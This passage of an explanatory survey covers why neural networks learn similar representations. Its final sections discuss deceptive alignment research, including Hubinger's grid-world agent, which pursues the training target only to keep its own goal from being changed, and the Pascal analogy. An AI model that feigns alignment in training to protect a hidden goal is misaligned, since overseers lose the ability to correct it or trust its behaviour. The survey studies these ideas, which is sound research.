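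Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance between predictions that compares log probabilities, so that unlikely outputs also count. They proved that if this distance is ε, a measure of the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of neurons in the layer. The bound is weak in practice. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, it is informative only if ε is below 0.0005, and their CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply.

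The theorem and its failure suggest one reason language models agree so well with each other. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has one correct label, so training does little to make a classifier get the second most likely label right. A passage of text can continue in several ways, and a good language model has to estimate the probability of each. This should constrain the representation more tightly, though Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

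They also found some support for the capacity argument. They trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons, on the simple task of labelling points in a plane by their angle. Wider networks were more similar to one another in both their predictions and their representations.

### How training might choose one solution

If many representations work equally well, the training procedure may determine which one a network learns. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, showed how this can happen in deep linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Fixed matrices before and after the trained layers stand in for the rest of a larger system. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and starting weights. Each also receives its own invertible linear transformation of the inputs, as a simple model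 of one network receiving pictures and another captions. Both must predict the same outputs, which contain random noise.

Almost none of the perfect solutions agree, because a later layer can cancel any invertible change to an earlier one, and most such changes alter the kernel. Stochastic gradient descent still tends towards particular solutions because it takes finite steps on small batches of data. To a first approximation, it minimises the error plus a small penalty on the squared gradients of individual examples. Noise in the outputs keeps this penalty above zero even when the network is as accurate as possible.

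The worked example shows how the penalty chooses. Suppose a network receives f₁ and f₂ and has to reproduce both, with equal noise in the two outputs. Its hidden layer multiplies f₁ by a and f₂ by b, and its readout divides by the same numbers. The penalty is then proportional to

a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²

The gradients of the readout's weights grow with the hidden activations, which gives the terms a² and b². The gradients of the first layer's weights grow with the readout's weights, which gives 1/a² and 1/b². These four terms sum to 4 for network A, where a = b = 1, and to about 102 for networks C and D. The penalty therefore pushes C and D towards A or a rotation of it, such as B. A and its rotations all have a CKA of 1 with one another.

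Ziyin and Chuang prove more generally that, at the minimum of the penalised error, every layer of one network has the same kernel as every layer of the other, up to scale. They point out that none of the three pressures is responsible for this. Every solution in their model computes the same function for the same task, so the solutions don't differ in capacity, generality or the simplicity of what they compute.

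The result depends on quite specific conditions, and the proof suggests several ways to break it:

- Infinitely small training steps remove the penalty, so the result depends on the starting weights.
- Weight decay leaves a trace of the input's format in the hidden layers.
- Networks that have to predict differently transformed outputs learn different representations.
- Training may stop at a solution that is not optimal, or may be unable to reach a shared solution because steps near it would be unstable.
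- Each network may receive information that the other lacks and that the outputs depend on.

Weight decay removes the influence of the starting weights but not that of the input's format. This is consistent with the finding by Shi and colleagues that weight decay helped separate runs agree, because both runs in their experiments received the same inputs. In the example, suppose a second network receives (10f₁, f₂) instead of (f₁, f₂). Under the gradient penalty, its first layer cancels the stretch completely, and its hidden layer ends up proportional to (f₁, f₂). Weight decay favours layers of equal size, so the first layer cancels only part of the stretch and the hidden layer becomes (3.16f₁, f₂), whose CKA with network A is 0.77.

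In this model, a network's representation depends on what the network has to produce, but not on the form of its inputs. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has yet tested this prediction. The dependence on outputs may matter more for real systems.

It is unclear how much of the proof carries over to practical networks. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, object that if every layer has the same representation up to rotation and scale, the whole network is equivalent to a single layer. But linear probes show that later layers in real networks arrange information quite differently from early ones.

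### Contrastive learning and pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues give their own mathematical argument for what the shared representation might be. They treat the world as a stream of events and, for simplicity, assume that each event has exactly one photograph and one description, and that no two events share either.

A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from two random moments. It gives each pair a score, the dot product f(a)·f(b) of the two vectors. The best possible score follows in a few steps:

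1. Observations a and b appear as a true pair with probability P(a, b). They appear as a random pair with probability P(a)P(b).
2. If the learner receives equal numbers of true and random pairs, the odds that this pair is true are P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)).
3. Training uses a loss that is lowest when the score equals the logarithm of the odds.
4. The best representation therefore satisfies f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

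The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive when they occur together more often than by chance, zero when they are independent, and negative when they occur together less often. If true pairs are more or less common than random ones, every score shifts by the same constant.

In a hypothetical world with two events, seeing a dog and seeing a car, the chance of seeing a dog at two neighbouring moments is 0.4, and so is the chance of seeing a car at both. The chance of a dog and then a car is 0.1, as is the chance of a car and then a dog. Each event has a total probability of 0.5, so if the two moments were independent, each combination would have a probability of 0.25.

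| Pair of events | Probability | PMI from pictures | PMI from the words "dog" and "car" | PMI when "thing" covers both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dog | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Car, car | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Dog, car (either order) | 0.1 each | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0 |

The entries are log(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.47 and log(0.1/0.25) ≈ −0.92. They are the same for pictures and for words because renaming the events doesn't change how often they occur together. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on words should end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant.

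The constant is necessary here because no two vectors have exactly the dot products in the table. The squared length of their sum would be 0.47 + 0.47 − 0.92 − 0.92, which is negative. Adding 0.22 to every entry gives 0.69 and −0.69, and a single neuron can produce these values if its activation is 0.83 for the dog and −0.83 for the car. Huh and colleagues prove that some constant always works if the events co-occur smoothly enough.

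Now suppose the descriptions use the word "thing" for both animals and vehicles, so the text is just "thing" repeated. The probability of "thing" followed by "thing" is 1, and its PMI is log 1 = 0. The text network gives dogs and cars the same vector, while the picture network keeps them far apart, and more such text won't change this. Real language is much richer, but many captions omit things that a picture shows, and different pictures can have the same caption.

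Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs and computed the PMI of each pair of colours. The resulting map of colours roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people. Two language models' representations of 20 colour words gave a similar layout. This is encouraging because one of the two models learned by predicting missing words, not by contrastive training. But the test is small, and both colour words and photographs reflect human vision.

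Bangachev and colleagues raise four problems with PMI as a general explanation:

- Different datasets may have different co-occurrence statistics. If dogs and cars appeared together more often in text, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the PMI values would be 0.18 and −0.22.
- Networks represent things with at most a few thousand numbers, while a PMI table for billions of inputs may be too complex for vectors of that length to reproduce.
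- Models such as CLIP also learn a scaling factor for their scores during training, and this changes which representation is best.
- The derivation covers contrastive learners, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token.

The choice of loss matters even among contrastive learners. The spectral contrastive loss, which Shi and colleagues compared with InfoNCE, has its optimum at the ratio itself (1.6 and 0.4) instead of at its logarithm.

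### Shared attributes in different proportions

Bangachev and colleagues propose that what networks share is a list of which attributes each object has. They build on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. Their model is

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the object X has, and it is the same for every network. M lists the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies M and Z entry by entry. The columns of A are the directions. M, A and the noise depend on the network and its training.

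A photograph of a dog by day has two of the four attributes dog, car, day and night. If every attribute has strength 1 and the attributes' directions are at right angles, the dot product of two photographs is the number of attributes they share. For the dog by day, this is 1 with the dog at night, 1 with the car by day and 0 with the car at night. If another network represents dog and car ten times as strongly, these dot products become 100, 1 and 0. Both networks represent the same attributes, but they place the photographs at different distances from one another.

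This accounts for the pattern in the measurements better than PMI does. Objects that share many attributes should be neighbours in any network with little noise, while exact distances should vary. It could also explain why vision and language models stop agreeing on neighbours in very large sets, which contain many items with nearly the same attributes. The order among those items depends on the strengths and the noise.

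Bangachev and colleagues tested each part of the model on 30 representations from language models, vision models and models trained on both:

- They trained a sparse autoencoder on each representation and compared nearest neighbours before and after. Agreement was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original activations, especially when one model handled images and the other text.
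- Subtracting the average vector and rescaling, which removes one difference between networks, raised the agreement for every pair.
- They compared representations of English words, in groups of 500 from the most common to the rarest. Language models and text embedding models agreed more on common words. The loss of agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, which is how the error of an average shrinks as the sample grows. The pattern held when they looked only at words of a single token or a single part of speech.

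The evidence from word frequency is the most informative because it links agreement to the amount of data about each thing, not just to model size. The autoencoder evidence is harder to interpret because even two autoencoders trained on the same network disagree about many of their features. The largest models had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models.

### Reality or the human record

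All these arguments predict that networks trained on related data will agree to some extent, but they leave open what the networks converge on. Huh and colleagues say it is a representation of reality, or more exactly of the joint distribution of the events that produce the data. Their critics accept much of the evidence but say it is a representation of the world as humans record it.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) separate five easily confused claims: that representations have a common structure, that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They accept the first, reject the last and take no position on the other three.

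Ramidi and Scharp's main argument against fundamental reality uses words for things that don't exist. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as the words for serpent and monster, yet there are no dragons to describe. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", depend on the person who uses them. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled. Ramidi and Scharp explain the common structure by its history. People experience things together, so they write about them and photograph them together, and networks learn the resulting patterns.

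They also stress that much of the data reflects human bodies. Cameras record roughly the light that people can see, from about 380 to 780 nanometres, usually from human eye level. Audio equipment covers the range of human hearing, and compression discards what people are unlikely to notice. Satellite images and medical scans would add variety, but people also designed those instruments and chose what to point them at.

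*Reality and Practice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. The endpoint in the contrastive argument is a statistic of the data, and the kernels only compare items with one another, so the formalism does not require an ideal reality behind them. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which tied the meaning of words to their use. On this reading, networks converge on a system of human practices that itself changes over time.

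Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, question whether similarity scores can show what a network represents. They use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, the state might stand for dogs, for dogs or horses, or for a certain pattern of light. Two networks could share both that state and the confusion, and score as perfectly similar. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which kernels do not measure.

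Some of this dispute is about wording. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" could be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, and suggest that this may be closer to Plato's intention. They also name researchers' preference for human-like systems and the available hardware as possible causes of convergence. The modest reading of their claim is that networks learn the statistics of whatever generated their data. The dragon example doesn't count against this reading, because people do write about dragons and serpents together. The critics' arguments count mainly against the stronger reading, that agreement between networks is evidence that they have found the world's own categories.

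### What would tell the two views apart

The evidence so far fits both views, because photographs and text come from the same world and the same species. The views make different predictions only when records differ for reasons other than differences in the world. Ramidi and Scharp propose, but did not run, three tests of this kind, using simulated worlds, data from different cultures and recordings from other species. The table shows what each view predicts for these tests and for a fourth, which uses instruments that don't imitate human senses.

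| Test | If networks converge on the world's structure | If they converge on the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate a world with known event probabilities and record it in several biased ways | Networks approach the known probabilities as the records grow in size and variety | Each network keeps the bias of its own records |
| Train language models on texts from cultures with little contact | They agree on social and abstract ideas as well as physical ones | They agree less where ways of life differ |
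| Train on infrared images, ultrasound or similar recordings | Their groupings match those of networks trained on ordinary photographs | Their groupings suit the instrument |
| Compare networks with the brain activity of other species | Agreement extends beyond what the species need in common | Agreement stops at shared needs and senses |

The simulation would give the clearest answer because the researchers would know the true probabilities. The other tests have no known correct answer, and a low score could simply mean that one dataset was too small or contained less information. The contrastive argument already predicts that a learner given only one biased record will reproduce its bias, as the change from −0.92 to −0.22 shows, but it is not yet known whether varied records would cancel each other's biases.

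All four tests would also need to vary the architecture and training objective, and to include untrained networks. Otherwise, networks could agree because they share a design. Ramidi and Scharp note that contrastive losses push vectors towards a standard shape, which could make separately trained networks easier to match regardless of what their data describe.

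## Similar representations with different functions

Two networks with identical hidden layers can give different answers if their readouts differ. Networks with dissimilar representations can also give identical answers, as networks C and D from the worked example can with a CKA of 0.02.

Almudévar and Ortega treat representational similarity as agreement on the hardest possible task, reconstructing the whole input. They prove that two representations that agree on this task must also agree on every task whose answer depends only on the input. Agreement on a single task does not imply similar representations, because two networks can do the task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details. The theorem concerns what a readout could extract from a representation, so two networks with the same hidden layer can still give different answers if their readouts differ.

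### Every solution of a small linear network

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every perfect solution for a two-layer linear network. The network's output is W₂W₁x and its hidden representation is h = W₁x, so the second layer can cancel any invertible linear change to the first.

The simplest case has one training example. Suppose a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output has to produce 1 for the input (1, 0). The hidden neuron computes h = ax₁ + cx₂, and the output is bh. On the training example, h equals a and the output equals ab, so training requires only that ab = 1. The weight c can have any value because x₂ was zero. Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of solution, which look like this in the small network:

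| Kind of solution | What is smallest | Possible a | Possible c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any perfect solution | Nothing | Any number except 0 | Any |
| Least squares | The overall function, (ab)² + (bc)² | Any number except 0 | 0 |
| Minimum representation norm | Activations and readout weights, a² + b² | 1 or −1 | Any |
| Minimum weight norm | All weights, a² + b² + c² | 1 or −1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the hidden representation of the training input can be 1 or 1,000. With many inputs, the same freedom allows almost any arrangement of the representations. The researchers call these representations task-agnostic. For a network that had to place items in a hierarchy, they chose a perfect solution whose hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant, so the similarities between items had nothing to do with the hierarchy. In the last two rows, the training data completely determine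 the similarities between inputs, so they call these representations task-specific.

Braun and colleagues randomly moved networks between weight settings that solved the task perfectly, to see how similarity scores changed. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but a network with the smallest weights and one with the smallest activations did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted to a network's starting representation soon failed as the network moved, although the network's outputs on the training data never changed.

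### What favours task-specific representations

Accuracy on new data does not favour them. The small network's output is abx₁ + bcx₂, which depends on the products ab and bc but not on a alone. Random noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to (ab)² + (bc)², which favours c = 0 but again does not determine a.

Random noise in the weights adds an error proportional to a² + b², if the noise in the two layers is scaled suitably. With ab = 1, this sum is 2 when a is 1 and 100.01 when a is 10, because the large activation multiplies any error in the readout weight. Robustness to noisy weights therefore requires a task-specific representation. The gradient penalty in Ziyin and Chuang's analysis of training has the same form, so it favours the same balance between layers.

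Braun and colleagues adjusted a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits until the activations of its 1,024 hidden neurons for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the training set stayed the same. In a separate test, they made changes that exactly preserved the network's function, such as adding neurons that the readout ignores. Without noise, the changed networks were as accurate as the originals, but most lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

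These results show what is possible but don't establish how often it happens. The analysis doesn't model how training finds a solution. The digit classifier had a task-specific representation after ordinary training from small weights, and the elephants appeared only because the researchers deliberately added them.

### Recurrent networks with different geometry

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce recurrent networks whose representations differ in geometry but whose mechanisms are similar. The networks clustered by architecture when compared with SVCCA, but they computed with much the same fixed points. To compare mechanisms, they started each memory network slightly away from each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where it went. This gave a graph of transitions between fixed points that ignores their exact positions. The graphs were very similar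 across architectures.

In another task, a network received a number and had to produce a wave with the corresponding frequency. Networks of every architecture had one fixed point per frequency, and their states circled around it at about the right speed. In the third task, the network had to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All the architectures stored the running total as a position along a line of fixed points. The simplest architecture used a single direction, while those with gates, which control what the network remembers, spread the total over many. The arrangement of the fixed points also varied with the nonlinear function, so the mechanisms were not identical.

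Higher SVCCA similarity also did not always mean that two networks were more alike in function. In one example from the third task, a trained tanh network was more similar by SVCCA to two untrained networks than to a trained ReLU network, although only the trained networks could do the task.

The researchers could compare fixed points only between networks that had the same number of them, so they left out the fewer than 10 per cent that differed. Turner (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found more variety, with a handful of distinct types of solution for each task. The type a network learned depended on its initial connections, and the differences sometimes became visible only when networks had to extrapolate. Networks that behave alike on familiar inputs may therefore use different mechanisms.

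### Language models on problems they fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They used 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 800 problems, 200 each from tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday events (HellaSwag), and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt.

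The main analysis covered 14 models, which form 91 pairs. Usama and Chang called a problem hard if at most 4 of the 14 solved it (201 problems) and easy if at least 10 did (224 problems). They also split each model's layers at the first point where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

| Comparison | Mean CKA | Mean neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
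| Hard problems | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy problems | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Layers before correctness is decodable | 0.875 | |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 | |
| Trained models, all 800 problems | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained models, all 800 problems | 0.864 | 0.592 |

The models were more alike on problems they failed than on problems they solved. The two largest models showed the same pattern, with similarity scores of 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems a model spreads its attention more evenly over the prompt, which reduces differences between models. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value, but this does not show that diffuse attention caused the similarity.

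Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When they applied it to another model, the probe's predictions were right 66 per cent of the time. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers. They conclude that models share a way of encoding the input but not a way of reasoning about it.

### Testing the study's scores

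The CKA scores were not debiased. Usama and Chang used the ordinary formula and argue that centring the activations and checking nearest neighbours reduce the problem of having few inputs and many neurons. Centring doesn't help, because ordinary CKA already includes it. Murphy and colleagues give an approximate chance score for layers of unequal width:

d₁d₂ / √((d₁² + (n + 1)d₁)(d₂² + (n + 1)d₂))

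For 201 problems and layers of 1,536 and 4,096 neurons, typical of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, random numbers would score 0.92, which is higher than both 0.897 and 0.830. Real activations have a lower chance score, so the models are not necessarily less alike than random numbers. But that chance score could still be high, and without a shuffled control it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.897 reflects similarity between the models.

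The gap between hard and easy problems is more reliable than the scores themselves. If the chance score is D/(n + D), where n is the number of problems and D is the effective number of dimensions, and D is the same for both groups, then the hard group's slightly smaller size can add at most 0.03 to the gap. The observed gap is 0.067. Neighbour overlap shows a similar gap, and its chance level is only about 0.02 to 0.05. Usama and Chang also compared four base models without instruction tuning. CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems none of them solved and 0.827 on the 100 all of them solved. Group size should narrow this gap, because the smaller group should have the higher chance score.

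The gap may not reflect a difference in reasoning. Each group mixes four benchmarks, and any two models will separate mathematics problems from science questions, so a different mix of benchmarks could change the score by itself. Within single benchmarks, hard problems scored higher by 0.110 in science and 0.084 in misconceptions, but by only 0.007 in everyday events. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic must work alike because it has few correct methods, but they acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the result. Group size may also matter much more within single benchmarks, because each has only 200 problems to divide into three groups. With 100 effective dimensions, the chance score is 0.71 for 40 problems and 0.50 for 100.

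Inflated CKA cannot explain the fall from 0.875 to 0.274, because it would raise the lower score too. The fall is hard to reconcile with the same study's CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. A low CKA may also reflect different dominant directions, as in networks C and D, rather than different information. The activations come from the end of the prompt, where the last layers are preparing the first token of the reply, so some of the difference may be in how models begin an answer.

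The evidence about correctness is weaker still. A probe that always gave the more common answer would be right 62.9 per cent of the time. The transferred probe did only about 3 points better, and could have done so by recognising the kinds of problem that most models fail. The 1.5 per cent figure came from the five problems that all 14 models solved. In a larger test, on problems that at least 10 models solved, the deletion changed 5.5 per cent of answers. A probe this weak may have missed most of the relevant information, and a model can produce a correct answer without representing whether it will be correct. The experiment therefore does not show that models share information they never use.

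The untrained models are the study's most useful control. They scored higher than trained models on both measures, and their neighbour overlap of 0.592 is far above chance. Networks with random weights cannot reason, so their similarity must come from receiving the same text and having similar architectures. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less alike. At the least, a raw score of 0.86 between two language models is not evidence that they learned the same thing.

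### Changing the meaning of a sentence

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested more directly what the agreement depends on. They used RSA to compare 16 language models in pairs, then altered the sentences given to one model in each pair. If the agreement depends on an aspect of meaning, altering that aspect should lower the RSA score.

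Swapping who did what, as in changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", barely changed the agreement score between the two models. Replacing "nobody" with "a person" and similar changes to a sentence's logic lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Scrambling the word order lowered it from 0.47 to 0.22, but paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.44, so the agreement doesn't come from the words alone. The score was still 0.31 when both models received lists of invented words.

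The method compares each altered sentence with all the other original sentences but not with its own original, where swapping roles should matter most. The small effect of the swap therefore does not mean that the models confuse the two versions. The result shows that two models can agree closely on a set of sentences whether or not they agree about who advised whom.

Wu and Khosla also found that models agreed much less on fine distinctions. RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but about 0.10 over only those pairs in which one sentence was among the closest 0.5 per cent to the other. This qualifies the close agreement that Koepke and colleagues found between language models reading descriptions of pictures. The difference may come partly from the models, since the 16 included older ones such as GPT-2. The test is also demanding, because distances between close sentences differ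 so little that small disagreements can reorder them.

### The mark of the training objective

If representations depended only on the world, vision models would form much the same ones whether they learned from labels, from captions or from images alone. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then measured how strongly the pairs' similarities on one dataset correlated with those on another. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

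How well similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another depended more on the training objective than on architecture or model size. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, carried over best. Similarities involving models trained to classify images carried over worst, especially when the other model had learned from captions. Models trained on captions were the most alike overall. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, which suit some datasets better than others.

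On some datasets, models could be similarly accurate without having similar representations. Many pairs of accurate ImageNet models had low representational similarity (CKA). No such pairs appeared on narrower datasets, such as photographs of flowers, perhaps because only a few features distinguish closely related classes. Varied photographs contain more cues, such as the background, so models can classify them accurately using different cues.

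Objective and training data varied together in this collection. For example, only models trained on captions used the largest datasets, so some of the apparent effect of the objective may come from the data. The CIFAR-5m experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which the objective mattered more than the seed, avoid this problem because all the networks were trained on the same images.

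## Arguments about whether shared concepts imply shared goals

A training objective can affect a network's features, but two networks with identical features can still have different goals. Suppose two agents choosing between options represent each one by the same two numbers, one for how much it helped the user and one for how much approval the system recorded. Agent H values helping the user, and agent R values recorded approval.

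| Option | Help | Approval | Value to H | Value to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, option 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Training, option 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later, option 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Later, option 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

In training, the two features always agree, so the agents make the same choices. When they later choose between (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 1.0), H takes the first option, which helps the user more, and R takes the second, which gets more approval. Their activation matrices are identical for these options and any others, so CKA, CCA, RSA and neighbour overlap are all exactly 1.

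Many other readouts fit the training choices equally well. An agent that values an option at p × help + q × approval chooses correctly in training whenever p + q is positive. An agent with p = −1 and q = 2 therefore chooses correctly in training, even though it assigns negative value to helping the user.

Stitching can also miss the difference between approval and help, because a connector trained only on the training options could pass on one in place of the other without any penalty.

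The example proves that two agents can have identical features and different goals. It doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a pair, because we chose the readouts by hand. It also assumes that an agent's goal is a separate part, added to features that would be the same without it. Most of the dispute is about that assumption.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for a broader separation between intelligence and goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this view, a very capable system could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

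The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth doing and then want to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire, which would answer the objection. Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right, because an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides any beliefs that motivate by themselves, or might become highly intelligent without acquiring such beliefs.

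Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal could still be hard in practice. Like the example of H and R, the thesis therefore doesn't show what training tends to produce. Bostrom does not think all pairings of intelligence and goals are equally likely in practice, since he says a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build than human-like values.

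### Goals as pointers into a world model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how a system's concepts and goals might separate during training. It considers trained systems that themselves search for actions that score well on some internal goal. Training can build its objective into that goal, or the system can learn about the objective as a fact about the world while pursuing a different goal.

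In one toy case, an agent moves around a 3-by-3 grid for five episodes, the first two of which are training. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B during training, an update changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. An agent that wants A needs the same map of the grid and may also know what training rewards. In training, it behaves identically to an agent that wants B but goes to A to keep its goal.

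Another of their examples shows that informative data may not determine which goal an agent learns. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards the agent when the lamp is on. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it is for the lamp, but training selects agents by their actions, which are the same.

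Hubinger and colleagues also described an intermediate case, in which the system's goal is modified to "point to" its own knowledge of the training objective. Hubinger (2022) built an argument on this idea in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He treats a model as having three parts: a world model, a procedure for finding plans, and a goal, though he says real models may not look like this. He also assumes training so demanding that any successful model must fully understand the world and what its developers want. Under these assumptions, all successful models have essentially the same world model and planning procedure, and only their goals differ.

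He compares the possibilities to three people who follow the Bible perfectly, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus already wants what God wants. Martin Luther wants to follow whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal wants something else and obeys in order to avoid hell. All three understand the Bible equally well. The model corresponding to Jesus has the full training objective as its goal, the one corresponding to Luther has a goal that points to that objective, and the one corresponding to Pascal has any long-term goal that gives it a reason to behave well for now.

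A pointer can pick out the wrong thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but sometimes it follows a person. Similarly, a model meant to do what its developers want might instead point to one person's words or to a number stored on a computer. H and R are a small example, with two pointers into the same pair of features.

Hubinger considers a world in which similar training processes always converge on the same simple solution. He thinks this is slightly more likely than a world in which chance events early in training matter a great deal, and he argues that the simple solution would probably be deceptive. If so, all the training runs might share the same wrong goal.

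### Retargeting the search

The same separation could make goals easier to correct. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because the world is organised in a way that favours them. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP interview, he distinguishes structure in the world from structure inside a trained system. Given this distinction, the claim that a system's internal organisation will reflect the world's could be false.

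Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, combined this hypothesis with the assumption that advanced systems contain a general search process, which can look for ways to achieve whatever goal it receives. Given excellent tools for reading a network's internals, he proposes the following:

1. Find the system's own concept of what the developers want it to pursue.
2. Find the search process.
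3. Connect the search process to that concept.

Repairing agent R would mean changing its weights on help and approval from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which is possible because R already represents help. Convergence would make such concepts easier to find, since researchers could use what they had learned from one network when looking inside another.

Wentworth acknowledges that the system may have no single concept for the target, so researchers may have to write it in terms of the concepts the system does have. He expects "user intention" to be easier to express than "human values". He thinks developers would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, before a badly aimed search became dangerous, and they would still have to choose the right target. He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

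In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected mainly to the assumption of a general search process. He argued that a system that can do 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and most of its intelligence would lie in how it came up with them. Changing the standard for choosing between the plans would leave the process that generates them aimed at the old goal.

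Shah and Wentworth discussed this using A*, an algorithm that finds routes by estimating how far each next step is from the destination. Shah argued that powerful estimates are specific to one goal, so researchers who changed the goal would have to replace the estimates too. Wentworth replied that a system can generate estimates automatically. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any destination. He also pointed out that people routinely take on unfamiliar jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. Shah eventually accepted that a system could work this way, but still expected real ones to rely mostly on skills specific to their training.

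Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. If it were told to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its methods for judging positions and its table of solved endgames would be of little use, so it would play the new game badly despite knowing chess. Other commenters replied that such specialised programs do not pose the greatest risk, and that a general system might pursue a new goal well enough, even if less efficiently. How much the lost efficiency matters depends partly on whether the system has to compete with others that have not been retargeted.

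### What competence at many goals requires

Agents with different goals may need much the same knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where an agent can get from any state to any other and each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. An agent that is good enough at many such goals must contain an approximate model of the probabilities of moving between states, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

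Their proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a faulty switch lights a lamp with probability 0.7. We ask the agent to press it ten times and to commit beforehand to one of two outcomes, either that the lamp lights at most k times or that it lights more than k times. When k is 6, "more than 6" happens about 65 per cent of the time, so a competent agent commits to it. When k is 7, "at most 7" happens about 62 per cent of the time, so the agent changes its choice. We can infer from where the choice changes that the probability is near 0.7, without examining the agent's internals or asking it to predict anything.

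If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

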